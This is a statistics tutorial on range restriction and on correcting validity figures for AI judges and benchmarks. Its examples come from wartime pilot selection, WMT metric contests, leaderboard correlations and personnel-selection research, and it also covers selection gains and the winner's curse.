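During the war, the Army Air Forces trained some would-be pilots regardless of their scores, which makes it possible to test both formulas. Training schools normally admitted only men who had passed a written qualifying examination and then, from late 1942, reached a minimum score on the aptitude tests. The Army's psychologists had to run the formula backwards to estimate how well the tests would have worked on everyone. *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) explains that they also wanted real data because laypeople find actual results more convincing than calculations, and because a statistician ought to check the assumptions behind a correction. Flanagan records that some regular officers thought it unwise to run a study that might reveal serious defects in procedures that seemed to be working.

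In 1943, about 40 recruiting boards let applicants enter pilot training without the usual period of college study. The boards accepted men who were physically fit and had no criminal record, however badly they did on the qualifying examination. The Army also left the men's aptitude scores off their service records so that the scores could not influence their instructors. Of the 1,143 men who entered training, 265 graduated.

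The psychologists analysed 1,036 of these men. The pilot score correlated .64 with success in the first two stages of training (Flanagan gives .66 for the full course). Only 136 of the men would have met the standard in force at the end of the war, which required a pass on the examination and a pilot score of at least 7 out of 9. Among those 136, the correlation was .18.

The simpler formula should be close enough here, because the pilot score did nearly all of the selecting. Flanagan reports that only 12 of the 405 men who failed the examination and entered training had pilot scores of 7 or more. In DuBois's table of scores, about 185 of the 1,275 men tested scored 7 or above, nearly two-thirds of them exactly 7. The standard deviation among those 185 men is about .70, compared with 2.04 for the whole group, so u is .34 and the formula would have predicted a validity of .27.

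The formula therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the drop from .64 to .18, and chance could account for the rest. With 136 men, an ordinary correlation has a margin of error of about .16. The margin is wider for the biserial correlation the psychologists used. That statistic estimates how closely the scores follow an underlying flying skill when the record shows only who passed and who failed. The psychologists also suspected that the actual standard for passing changed as the cadets improved. Schools were under pressure to fail a fixed share of each class, and when nearly all the cadets were able, reasons other than flying skill seemed to matter more.

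Assuming a normal distribution would have given a less accurate prediction here. Keeping the top 13 percent of a normal distribution gives a u of .43 and a predicted validity of .34. The actual spread was narrower because there were only three score values above the cut, and most of the men had the lowest of them. AI judges that use only a few round numbers will produce the same discrepancy.

The experiment also provides a milder test, this time of selection on another variable. About three in five of the men had passed the qualifying examination. Among them, the pilot score's validity was .59. DuBois gives the examination a correlation of about .66 with the pilot score and .50 with success in training. With those figures, the general formula predicts .56, which is very close. (The group is several times larger than the 136, so chance has less room to disturb the result.)

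The drop in validity of the separate tests that made up the pilot score is easier to misread. Among the 136 men, the validity of General Information fell from .46 to .20, Mechanical Principles from .44 to .03, and Complex Coordination, a test on an apparatus, from .40 to −.03. An examiner who had seen only these men might have discarded Mechanical Principles and Complex Coordination, though both were useful. These men had been selected on their total score, and a man with a low mark on one test could reach a total of 7 only by doing well on others. If we assume that Complex Coordination correlated .65 with the total, the general formula predicts that selection would reduce its validity from .40 to .05. A developer can be misled in the same way after adding up a judge's marks for accuracy, clarity and completeness, keeping the outputs with the highest totals, and checking which marks predict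 quality among them.

### The best four translation systems

In a well-known case from machine translation, correlations collapsed among the top candidates, though most of the collapse had other causes. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest for automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. For each language pair, the organisers correlate each metric's scores for whole translation systems with those systems' average human ratings. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma et al., 2019) repeated the calculation on fewer and fewer systems, dropping the one that people rated worst each time until four were left.

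Across all systems, the leading translation metrics correlated as highly as .9 with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that in 7 of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as weaker systems were removed, and was near zero or negative among the best four. This looked like evidence that the metrics could tell good systems from bad ones but could not compare good systems with each other, which is what researchers mostly need them for.

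Range restriction predicts part of this. The systems were selected on human ratings rather than the metric's scores, but the formula still applies if u is measured on the ratings. If a metric correlates .9 with human ratings across 16 systems, and the distributions are normal, the expected correlation among the best four is about .71, which is clearly lower but still far from zero.

Four systems are far too few to measure a correlation of .71. If that were the true value, a sample of four would still produce a negative correlation about 9 percent of the time, so some would be expected by chance in a contest with many metrics and 18 language pairs. Mathur and colleagues found that replacing one of the four systems in such a sample could completely reverse the correlation. In German-to-English translation, BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference,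 had a correlation of 1 with human ratings for the systems that people ranked second to fifth, and −1 for those ranked first to fourth.

To separate the effect of quality from the effect of sample size, Mathur and colleagues moved a fixed-size window up the ranking, from the worst systems to the best. If metrics failed on strong systems, the correlation should have declined as the window rose, but they found no consistent trend. The correlations varied widely in windows of four systems and were steadier in larger ones. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the correlation depends on how close together the systems are, which range restriction also implies. Any narrow band of candidates will have a low correlation, whether at the top, middle or bottom of the ranking.

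Outliers made the fall look steeper by raising the starting correlation. Among 22 systems translating from English to German, two were much worse than the rest. BLEU's correlation was .97 with these two included and .81 without them. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original text instead of a human reference, fell from .92 to −.01. It separated the two worst systems from the rest but had no detectable ability to rank the other 20. Removing an outlier can also raise the correlation. In translation from Gujarati to English, BLEU's rose from .83 to .97 because BLEU had placed the worst system too high.

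Such outliers, like the deliberately unhelpful answers in Landesberg's dataset, have to be removed from the pool before the calculation unless they will turn up in practice. Starting from .81 instead of .97, the formula predicts a correlation of .54 for BLEU among the best four of the remaining 20 English–German systems, and a sample of four would then give a negative correlation about one time in six. Narrow ranges, outliers and tiny samples together would produce roughly the results of 2019, so those results do not show that metrics become worse as translations improve. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to decide the question.

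Later contests have changed the metrics and the conditions but have done little to settle how well metrics separate the best systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models used as judges did well at scoring whole systems, while older metrics that use a human reference did better on single segments of text. This result does not show how well either kind of metric separates the best few systems.

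The organisers of the main translation contest in 2025 also chose harder texts. This addresses range restriction directly, since systems that all translate easy sentences well may differ more on difficult ones. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on simplifying the human evaluation of translations, lists a forthcoming findings paper whose title suggests that the organisers planned contrastive human evaluation for 2026. Comparing translations side by side should make it easier for people to separate systems of similar quality.

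### Correlations that change sign

The simpler formula never turns a positive correlation into a negative one, however strict the selection, because u is always positive. If a correlation changes sign in a selected group and the sample is too large for chance to explain it, either the assumptions don't hold or selection was based on some other variable.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports such a reversal on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models by their scores on six benchmarks. Two of these are MATH, which tests mathematics, and MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the two had a rank correlation of about .50. Among 188 models for which more detailed scores were public, the correlation was −.64 (95 percent confidence interval, −.71 to −.54). Neither benchmark is a true standard for the other, but the formula applies to any two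 measures. All 15 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively across the full set, but 6 correlated negatively among the 188.

The general formula gives a negative correlation among the selected models whenever abk is larger than R. Suppose two benchmarks correlate .50 and somebody selects models by the sum of the two scores. Each benchmark then correlates .87 with the sum. If the scores follow normal distributions, the correlation between the benchmarks drops to .04 among the top half of models and to −.33 among the top 10 percent. A model with a poor mathematics score can get into the top 10 percent only if its reasoning score is very good, so the selected models that are weak on one benchmark tend to be strong on the other. Keeping the best 188 of 4,576 in this way would give a correlation of −.44.

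Nobody chose the 188 models by that sum, so this only shows that a reversal this large is possible. The sample consists of models with detailed public scores, so it over-represents well-known models. If models become well known partly by being very good at something, selecting for fame could have an effect similar to selecting for a high total.

Grouping can also reverse a correlation. Comparing only models of the same size holds size constant, so k equals 1. If size correlated .80 with both benchmarks, and the benchmarks correlated .50 with each other in the whole population, their correlation among models of any one size would be −.39. Although larger models would tend to do better on both benchmarks, models of the same size that scored higher on one would tend to score lower on the other.

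Sha and Zhao's figures suggest that model size explains only a small part of the reversal, although they attribute it largely to size. When they controlled for size, the correlation in the full population fell to .32 but stayed positive, and the correlation among the 188 models barely changed, at −.63. Most of the difference must come from something else about how these models came to be in the group or how their makers trained them, and Sha and Zhao allow for this when they mention additional selection and styles of training. The reversal was also stronger among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), where the correlation was −.68, than among the 50 larger ones, where it was −.30.

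However, two other benchmarks on the leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlated .96 both in the full population and among the 188 models. This fits the pattern in the table of judges, where the strongest judge lost the smallest share of its validity. Among the top 10 percent of models by BBH score, the formula predicts that the two benchmarks would still correlate .82.

Agreement between benchmarks can rise and then fall as models get stronger. Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 models by average score and moved a window of 500 models up the ranking. Within each window, they estimated how many independent measures the six benchmarks amounted to, on a scale where 1 means all six rank the models identically and 6 means they are unrelated. The estimate was 2.65 for the weakest models, 1.40 for models in the upper middle, and 2.52 for the strongest. A developer who had checked the benchmarks only on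 upper-middle models would have expected much closer agreement on the strongest models than there was.

A negative correlation between two measures also limits how well a combined score can represent both. Sha and Zhao prove that if two measures have a correlation of ρ, no weighted average of them with positive weights can correlate with both at more than √((1 + ρ) / 2). For MATH and MuSR among the 188 models, that limit is .42. Someone choosing among those models by an average of the two scores would have a poor guide to at least one of the two abilities.

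## Correct a validity figure measured on selected outputs

Developers often know the true quality only of outputs that passed a filter. Suppose the judge in the worked example has scored 1,000 answers, users have seen the top 100, and experts have rated only those 100. The judge's validity among them is .29. That figure needs no correction if the developer wants to predict how well the judge orders finalists. But to decide whether the judge should screen the next 1,000 answers, or to compare it with a rival tested on unfiltered outputs, the developer must measure or estimate its validity in the whole pool.

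Psychologists have developed several corrections for validity figures that come only from people already hired, and the right one depends on the basis on which those people were selected. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, trace the best-known formulas to a 1949 textbook by R. L. Thorndike. Psychologists still call two of them by the numbers Thorndike gave them, Case II and Case III.

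### Selection on the judge's own score

Case II applies when the developer kept the outputs with the highest scores and nothing else influenced the choice. It is the formula for shrinkage among the top outputs, solved for R:

R = r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²))

Here r is the validity among the kept outputs, and u is the narrowing of the scores. For the judge, r is .29 (.295 before rounding) and u is .41. The sum under the root is .087 + .154, or .241, and its square root is .491. Dividing .295 by .491 gives .60, the validity we assumed for the whole pool.

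According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the correction requires selection to depend on the score alone. Like the forward calculation, it also assumes a straight-line relationship between scores and ratings, with equally spread errors. The straight line is a bigger assumption here than in the forward calculation, because the developer has ratings for only a tenth of the pool and is extending the line found there across the unrated nine-tenths.

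The value of r also has to be computed from the scores used to select the answers, because scoring the same answers again produces a different variable.

An error in u carries straight through to the answer. This is what the formula makes of the same .29 with different values of u:

| u used in the correction | .30 | .41 | .60 | .80 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated validity in the pool | .72 | .60 | .46 | .36 | .29 |

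Keeping the top half of a normal distribution gives a u of .60. A developer who believed the filter had kept half the answers, when it had kept a tenth, would therefore report .46.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 rated answers, the 95 percent confidence interval around .29 runs from .10 to .46, and correcting both ends gives .25 to .79. With 30 rated answers, an interval from −.07 to .59 becomes −.18 to .87. *Indirect Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the simpler rule of enlarging the standard error by the same factor as the correlation. That factor is about two here, so the interval for 100 answers would run from .23 to .97. This is wider than it should be, because the Case II curve flattens as correlations approach 1, but even the interval from .25 to .79 is too wide to distinguish a poor judge from an excellent one.

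In the Army Air Forces' pilot experiment, for example, u was .34, and Case II corrects the validity of .18 among the 136 qualified men to .47. The validity for the whole group was .64. If .18 is treated as an ordinary correlation, its interval runs from .01 to .34, and the correction widens this to between .04 and .73. The corrected interval includes the true figure, but it also includes validities so low that the test would hardly work, so the Army could not have used any formula to determine how good its test was from the 136 men alone.

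### Selection on another recorded score

A developer who has used one judge for months may want to try a new one. The experts have rated only outputs that the old judge put in its top 10 percent, and the developer now has the new judge score those same outputs. The new judge did none of the selecting, so Case II is the wrong formula. Case III is the right one:

R = (r + ghw) / √((1 + g²w)(1 + h²w))

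Among the kept outputs, r is the new judge's validity, h is the old judge's validity, and g is the correlation between the two judges' scores. The term w is 1/u² − 1, where u is the narrowing of the old judge's scores.

The two judges from the previous section each have a validity of .60 in the pool and correlate .70 with each other. Among outputs in the old judge's top 10 percent, the new judge's validity (r) is .39, its correlation with the old judge (g) is .37, and the old judge's validity (h) is .29. The standard deviation of the old judge's scores is .41 of its pool value (u), so w is 4.95. The numerator is .39 + .53, or .92, and the denominator is 1.54. The corrected validity is therefore .60, which matches the new judge's validity in the pool.

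Le and Schmidt say that researchers who study hiring can seldom use Case III, because employers select partly on recommendation letters, impressions and other things that nobody scores. AI developers can use it more easily because their filters are mostly programs that produce a score. A developer can use Case III if they save those scores for the rejected outputs as well as the kept ones.

### Selection on something nobody recorded

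Sometimes no such score exists, as when users decide which answers to save or an employee picks examples by eye. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006) devised a correction for this situation in *Implications of direct and indirect range restriction for meta-analysis methods and findings*. The correction requires the judge's validity among the kept outputs, the u of the judge's own scores, and the judge's reliability.

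Suppose that the developer in the last example has lost all record of the old judge. The new judge's validity among the kept outputs is still .39, its scores there have a u of .77, and its reliability in the pool is .85. The calculation, following Le and Schmidt's account, goes like this:

1. Take the new judge's reliability among the kept outputs, which is .75 by the formula in the previous section.
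2. Divide the validity by the square root of that reliability. This removes the effect of noise in the judge's scores and gives .45.
3. Find u for the judge's scores without their noise, √((.77² − .15) / .85), which is .72. It is smaller than .77 because the selection narrowed the real differences between answers and left the noise alone.
4. Apply Case II to the .45 and the .72. The result, .57, is the validity that a noise-free version of the judge would have in the pool.
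5. Multiply by the square root of .85, since the developer will be using the noisy scores. This gives .53.

The answer falls short of .60 because the example breaks the main assumption of Hunter and colleagues' method, which is that the variable used for selection is related to true quality only through what the judge measures. The old judge's score reflected some aspects of quality that the new judge's score does not, so selecting on it weakened the relation between the new judge's score and true quality more than the new judge's u indicates. If the assumption had held, the validity among the kept outputs would have been about .45, and the five steps would have returned .60.

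In their tests, Le and Schmidt found the method more accurate than Case II even when its assumption failed. The same is true in the table here, where each row starts from an observed validity of .39 and the true value is .60.

| Correction | Estimated validity in the pool |
|---|---|
| None | .39 |
| Case II, with the new judge's own u of .77 | .48 |
| Unrecorded selection | .53 |
| Case III | .60 |
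| Case II, with a u of .41 inferred from the 10 percent kept | .72 |

Only the last row makes the judge look better than it is. It comes from a natural mistake, which is to look up the u for a tenth because the filter kept a tenth of the outputs, and then apply it to a judge that wasn't used for the filtering.

A plausible correction formula can also give a poor estimate on real data. *Indirect Selection* uses the records of several hundred people who took two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Scores on the mathematics part of the SAT correlated .61 with ACT scores in the full group and .49 among people who scored above 600 on the verbal part. One correction, based only on how far the range of mathematics scores had narrowed, raises the .49 to .57. A second, which also uses the narrowing of the ACT scores, raises it to .69. The first is closer to the full-group figure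 of .61. A developer who has ratings only for the selected outputs can't make that comparison, and would have to choose between the two corrections by reasoning about how the selection worked.

### Noise in the experts' ratings

Experts disagree with one another, so a single expert's rating is a noisy measure of quality. This noise makes the judge's measured validity lower than its true validity. Dividing the measured validity by the square root of the ratings' reliability corrects for this, where reliability is the correlation between two experts' independent ratings of the same outputs. Sackett and colleagues warn against instead using the agreement among one rater's ratings of different qualities. Those ratings tend to agree closely because they share one person's point of view, which is the main source of the error.

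The order of the corrections matters when the developer must correct for both unreliable ratings and selection. If two experts rated only the kept outputs, the correction for unreliability comes first, because the narrower range of quality has lowered their agreement, which describes only that group. Suppose the ratings have a reliability of .60 in the pool. Among the judge's top 10 percent, the reliability falls to .51, and the judge's validity against a single expert's ratings is .21. Dividing .21 by the square root of .51 gives .29, and applying Case II raises that to .60. If the developer applies Case II first, .21 becomes .46, and dividing by the square root of .51 gives .65, which is too high.

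A reliability figure and the correlation it is used to correct should come from the same group. A developer who knows the reliability in the whole pool can correct the correlation for selection first and then divide the result, .46, by the square root of the reliability, .60, which also gives a corrected value of .60.

A lower reliability estimate produces a larger correction, so the higher of two estimates is the more cautious choice. Hiring researchers have used both .52 and .60 for the reliability of supervisors' ratings. Correcting with .52 raises every validity figure by 39 percent, compared with 29 percent for .60. Sackett and colleagues advise researchers to obtain two ratings of the people in their own study if possible, and otherwise to look for reliability figures from similar settings.

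Correcting for unreliability can change a correlation substantially. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and compared the answers with 151 people's ratings of what the models wrote. The human ratings, averaged for each model, had reliabilities from .31 to .62 across five traits. For verbosity, the correction raised the correlation between self-description and ratings from .40 to .71.

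The corrected figure of .71 deserves little weight. The confidence interval around the original .40 ran from −.18 to .70, and multiplying the upper end by the same factor gives 1.25, when a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correction is more informative about the other four traits, where the corrected figures stayed between −.18 and .26. Contreras could therefore conclude that noisy ratings did not explain those low correlations.

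### The dispute over borrowed u ratios

All these formulas need a value for u, and for decades hiring researchers mostly borrowed it from other studies. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this had made many hiring methods look much more valid than they are. They lowered the accepted validities of many methods by .10 to .20, and acknowledged that they had used and taught the practices they criticised.

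They argue that in about 80 percent of studies of hiring methods, researchers give the test to people who already work for the employer and were hired on some other basis. The researchers know how much these employees' scores vary, but not how much the applicants' scores did, so they cannot calculate u. In the minority of studies that report u, researchers mainly tested applicants, often to decide whom to hire, and the scores narrow most in these studies. Reviewers took the average u from this minority and applied it to all the studies.

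Selection on a different method narrows the scores much less. *Indirect Selection* gives u for the test as √(1 − a² + a²v²), where a is the selecting variable's correlation with the test and v is the selecting variable's own u. Sackett and colleagues found no two different types of hiring method that correlated much above .50. At a correlation of .50, keeping the top 30 percent leaves the test with a u of .90, and correcting for that changes the validity very little.

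Other reviewers had inferred u from the share of applicants hired, which assumes that employers selected on the test alone. On average, 174 American colleges made offers to 62 percent of applicants, which would imply a u of about .65 for SAT scores if offers had depended only on the SAT. The actual u was about .83. In a review of job interviews, the reviewers had no information about how the employees had been hired, and assumed that only the top 5 percent of applicants had been. The studies for which they did have a u implied a figure nearer 50 percent.

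The most influential case was the validity of .51 for tests of cognitive ability. It came from John Hunter's 1983 analysis of hundreds of studies by the US Employment Service. The average validity was .28. Correcting for noise in supervisors' ratings raised it to .36, and correcting for range with a u of .67 raised it to .51. Employers in these studies had not seen the test scores. Sackett and colleagues calculate that for the scores to narrow that far, employers would have had to hire on something that correlated at least .80 with the test. At exactly .80, employers would also have had to hire only about the top 5 percent. Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range and arrived at .31. Removing that correction lowers the figure from .51 to .36, and the rest of the drop comes mostly from averaging in other sets of studies with lower results.

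Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) were among the critics, and Huy Le had helped to devise the correction for unrecorded selection. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, the three objected that leaving out the correction amounts to assuming a u of 1, meaning no range restriction, for every test, which nobody believes. Published values of u average around .70 for ability tests and .90 for personality tests. They argued that not knowing u is no evidence that it is close to 1. They also expected high correlations between old and new methods to become more common, as employers replace a written test with a game that measures the same ability, or select on a total that includes the test under study. If two tests are equally weighted and not negatively correlated, each correlates at least .71 with their sum. Where the applicants' spread is unknown, they would estimate it from national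 figures for applicants, reduced by about a tenth because applicants for one job vary less than applicants in general.

In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered that they had never opposed correction as such. They wrote that researchers should correct whenever they know u for the test, or know both u for the measure used to select people and that measure's correlation with the test. They accepted that selection can severely narrow the range of scores in some studies of current employees, but thought it implausible that such studies made up most of the literature.

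The two sides also disagree about what a 1984 review shows. Oh and colleagues cited it as finding similar validities whether researchers tested applicants or current employees. Sackett and colleagues pointed out that the rest of the cited sentence reports lower validities where employers had used the test to select. For ability tests, the average validities were .34 among current employees, .30 among applicants whose scores went unused, and .26 where employers had used the scores. If range restriction caused the whole difference between .34 and .26, the scores of the people hired on the test had about three-quarters of the spread found among current employees.

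The evidence on Hunter's figure favours Sackett and colleagues. A later reanalysis of the same studies found a u of .77 instead of .67, and adjusting it for the difference between one job's applicants and the whole workforce raises it to .86. A newer set of studies, about as large and run in the same way, gives .94. Case II corrects Hunter's .36 to .50 with the original u of .67, to .41 with the adjusted .86 and to .38 with the newest .94.

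With AI judges, range restriction can be large even when the evaluator did not do the selecting. The conclusion that it is small in such cases depends on interviews and ability tests measuring rather different things. Two AI judges may come from the same company, share much of their training and follow the same instructions, which puts them closer to the cases that Oh and colleagues describe. If the old judge kept the top 10 percent, the new judge's u is .89 when the two judges correlate .50, .77 when they correlate .70, and .57 when they correlate .90. A developer who assumed no restriction in the last case would seriously underrate the new judge.

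Borrowing a u from another model or benchmark is no safer, because u depends on the evaluator, the pool and the filter together. Suppose a benchmark's documentation reports a u of .41 for a judge after keeping only the tenth of outputs it scored highest. A developer's outputs went through a safety filter that also kept a tenth, but the filter's scores correlate only .30 with the judge's, so the judge's true u is .96. If the filter is related to quality only through what the judge's score captures, a judge with a validity of .60 in the full pool will have a validity of .59 among the outputs that pass. Correcting that .59 with the borrowed u would give .87 instead of .60.

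Developers usually have less reason than employers to borrow a value of u. If they saved the judge's scores for the whole pool, they can calculate u. If they deleted the rejected outputs, they can often run the same model on the same prompts again and score the new batch. Rerunning doesn't work if the model or the prompts have changed. Sackett and colleagues similarly advise employers to give a test to some current applicants solely to learn how much the scores vary. If no trustworthy u is available, they recommend reporting the uncorrected validity and adding that it is probably too low.

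### Samples that spread the scores too widely

Selection can also raise a correlation. Someone building a test for AI judges may keep only clearly good and clearly bad outputs, so that people can agree on the right answers. In such a sample u is greater than 1, and the validity comes out too high. *Indirect Selection* simulates a version of this. Two variables correlate .50 in a population, and both correlate .80 with a third. Among cases at least one standard deviation from the average on the third variable, in either direction, the correlation between the first two rises to .74.

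Suppose the developer in the worked example has experts rate only the top tenth and the bottom tenth of the 1,000 answers. With a normal distribution, u is 1.80, and a judge whose validity is .60 will show a correlation of .80 in this sample. Case II also corrects this figure, from .80 back to .60. But using the formula requires knowing that the sample was built this way, and a reader who sees a published correlation of .80 may not know that.

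In Contreras's study, people rated 300 of the 2,500 texts that the models had written. Contreras chose the 300 to include every model and low, middling and high scores from a panel of AI judges, and warns that deliberately widening the range this way raises agreement between people and judges on the subset. For guardedness, a model's tendency to be cautious and refuse, the human and AI ratings of the 25 models correlated .78 when both came from the 300 texts, and .63 when the AI ratings came from all 2,500.

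The wider range may not explain all of that difference. The .78 compares people's and judges' ratings of the same texts, but the judges' averages behind the .63 also include texts that no person read. The gap also varies by trait. It was about as large for deference (.38 against .25), but only .03 for responsiveness, .02 for boldness and zero for verbosity. Dividing the .78 by some factor to correct for the sampling would therefore be guesswork. It is better to report both figures and state which texts each one covers, as Contreras does.

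### Rating rejected outputs instead

When the rejected outputs still exist and experts can judge them, it is better to measure validity directly than to correct it. The developer has experts rate a random sample from the whole pool and calculates validity from those ratings. This requires neither u nor an assumption about how the outputs were selected. If the true validity is .60, a random sample of 30 typically gives a confidence interval from .31 to .79. The hundred ratings from the top tenth gave a slightly wider interval after correction, from .25 to .79. The random sample can also show whether expected quality follows a straight line.

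The developer can still use the hundred existing ratings. They can draw 30 answers at random from the 900 rejected ones, rate them, and calculate a weighted correlation over all 130. Each sampled rejected answer counts 30 times, because it represents 30 rejected answers, and each top answer counts once.

Correction is for cases where rating the rejected outputs is impossible or too expensive. Finding out how good a rejected research proposal was may mean carrying it out, and a company may have deleted rejected outputs for privacy reasons. The developer should then use Case II if selection used only the evaluator's own score, and Case III if it used another recorded score. If the basis for selection was not recorded, the method of Hunter and colleagues is a reasonable fallback, provided the developer knows the evaluator's reliability and the spread of its scores in the pool. With any of these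 methods, the developer should correct the confidence interval as well as the estimate.

Correcting the figure does not improve the judge's choices among the selected answers. A developer who corrects .29 to .60 has learned that the judge is useful for screening the 1,000 answers, but its validity among the 100 selected is still .29.

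## Estimate the gain from selection and discount the winner's score

The quality of the judge's top 100 answers depends on how far selection has raised them above the rest of the pool, which is a separate question from how well the judge ranks them.

If quality rises with score along a straight line, and both are in standard deviations from the pool's average, an output's expected quality is R times its score. The same holds for averages:

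average quality of the kept outputs = R × m

Here m is the average score of the kept outputs, the same figure used to calculate u. Psychologists call this the Naylor-Shine relation, after two researchers who used it in 1965. personnelSelectionUtility's *Continuous and monetary utility*, part of the guide to a statistics package, gives the example of an employer who uses a test with a validity of .35 and hires the top 20 percent. Those hired have an average score of 1.40, so their expected performance is .49 of a standard deviation above the average applicant's.

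The same calculation for three judges gives these gains in true quality:

| Share kept | Average score, m | Quality if R = .40 | Quality if R = .60 | Quality if R = .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 2.13 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.35 | 2.02 | 2.69 |

For the middle judge, average quality more than quadruples from the first row to the last, while validity among the kept outputs falls from .41 to .19.

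Stricter selection also requires more outputs for each one kept. Moving from the top 10 percent to the top 1 percent takes ten times as many and adds .55 to the average quality of those kept. The next tenfold increase adds only .42. Improving the judge may take less effort than generating more outputs. Reaching an average quality of 1.35 requires keeping only one output in a thousand with a judge whose validity is .40, but about one in thirty with a judge whose validity is .60.

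All of these gains are relative to choosing at random, which is rarely the alternative. Michael Sturman raised this objection to hiring studies, arguing that nearly every employer already uses references, interviews or something similar. When a new evaluator replaces an old one, the gain depends on the difference between their validities. In personnelSelectionUtility's example of 100 hires over three years, the estimated benefit of a test drops from $7.3 million to $3.1 million when the test is compared with an existing procedure of validity .20. A developer who replaces a judge of validity .50 with one of .60 and keeps the top tenth should expect a gain of .18 rather than 1.05.

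For best-of-N, m is the expected value of the highest of N scores, which is 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.51 for N = 100. A perfect judge has an R of 1, so its picks have an average quality of m, while an imperfect judge's picks average R × m. Recovery, the share of the possible improvement that a judge delivers, should therefore equal R, the judge's validity within prompts. This prediction can be tested with existing data.

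Landesberg's results fit this fairly well. Recovery and the correlation differed by at most about six points for every judge in the main comparisons. Recovery was far below the correlation in the small trial with four answers from a single model, but that trial had only 24 prompts, so the gap could be due to chance.

### How many of the kept outputs are good enough

Average quality is less useful when an output either works or doesn't, as with a mathematical proof. The developer then wants to know what share of the kept outputs will be good enough. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables of this share for employers who thought of a new worker as either satisfactory or not.

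The tables use the validity, the selection ratio and the base rate, which is the share of the pool that is good. They assume that score and quality are jointly normal, and count an output as good if its quality is above a fixed threshold. personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the share of kept outputs that are good as the probability that an output is both good and above the score cutoff, divided by the selection ratio. If half the pool is good, the validity is .50 and the employer keeps the top 10 percent, 84 percent of those kept will be good.

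The result is much less comfortable when good outputs are rare. These figures, calculated from the same formula, are for a judge with a validity of .60:

| Share kept | Good if base rate is 50% | Good if base rate is 10% | Good if base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 18% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 39% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 97% | 65% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 82% | 35% |

Suppose that a model proposes 1,000 research ideas and ten of them are worth pursuing. The top ten by score will contain about two of the good ones, so a developer who keeps only those ten will keep about eight bad ideas and discard about eight good ones. The selection may still be useful, because the top ten have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one good idea, compared with 10 percent for ten ideas picked at random. If somebody can examine all ten closely, the judge has reduced the number of ideas to review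 from 1,000 to ten. But if the developer must fund the highest-scoring idea without further review, it will probably be a bad one.

Weak evaluators help very little when successes are rare. According to the tables reprinted in O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables*, a test with a validity of .15 raises the share of satisfactory employees only from a base rate of 5 percent to 9 percent, even when the employer keeps just the top 5 percent.

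*A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors* (Waller, 2023) describes software that calculates any one of four quantities (validity, selection ratio, base rate and share of successes) from the other three. If the base rate is 1 percent and a developer wants half of the top 1 percent to be good, the validity must be about .88.

A low base rate is hard to measure. If one output in a hundred is good, a random sample of 50 will contain no good ones about 60 percent of the time, so the developer needs several hundred expert labels to distinguish a base rate of 1 percent from 3 percent.

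The tables can also mislead when errors vary with the score. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructed two sets of data on 1,000 imaginary people, both with a test validity of .65. In the first set, people with high test scores all performed well, while people with low scores performed at every level. The second set had the opposite pattern, with performance varying most among high scorers. Everyone in the top four score bands succeeded in the first set, but much smaller proportions did in the second. The Taylor-Russell formula gives the same result for both tests. Allred recommends showing the share of successes in each score band, which a developer can do with any labelled sample that includes enough high-scoring outputs.

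### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an expected score 2.51 standard deviations above the pool's average. With a validity of .60, its expected quality is only 1.50 standard deviations above average. The top-scoring output is usually good, but picking the highest score also favors outputs whose quality was overestimated, an effect called the winner's curse.

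Suppose the score estimates quality in the same units, so that each score equals quality plus an unrelated error, and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A validity of .60 means that quality accounts for 36 percent of the variance in scores, so the standard deviation of quality is 6 points and that of the errors is 8. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs scores about 25 points above average. Its expected quality is 36 percent of that, or 9 points above average, which is 1.50 standard deviations of quality. On average, error contributes the other 16 points, which is how much the score overstates the output's quality.

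Scoring the winner again exposes only a small part of that error. With a reliability of .85, the judge's second score for the winner would still be about 21 points above average. The remaining 12 points of overstatement come from errors the judge repeats, such as scoring confident prose too highly. A developer who tested for the winner's curse by rescoring the winner would conclude that it was mild.

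Some evaluators' scores don't need this discount. In the pool of eight answers, the errors were unrelated to the scores, so expected quality rose by one point for each additional point of score. Such scores already account for the evaluator's inaccuracy. Fitting a line that predicts true quality from score in a labelled random sample shows whether an AI judge's scores do the same. A slope of 1 means no discount is needed, and a slope of .36 means that expected quality rises by 36 percent of the difference in score.

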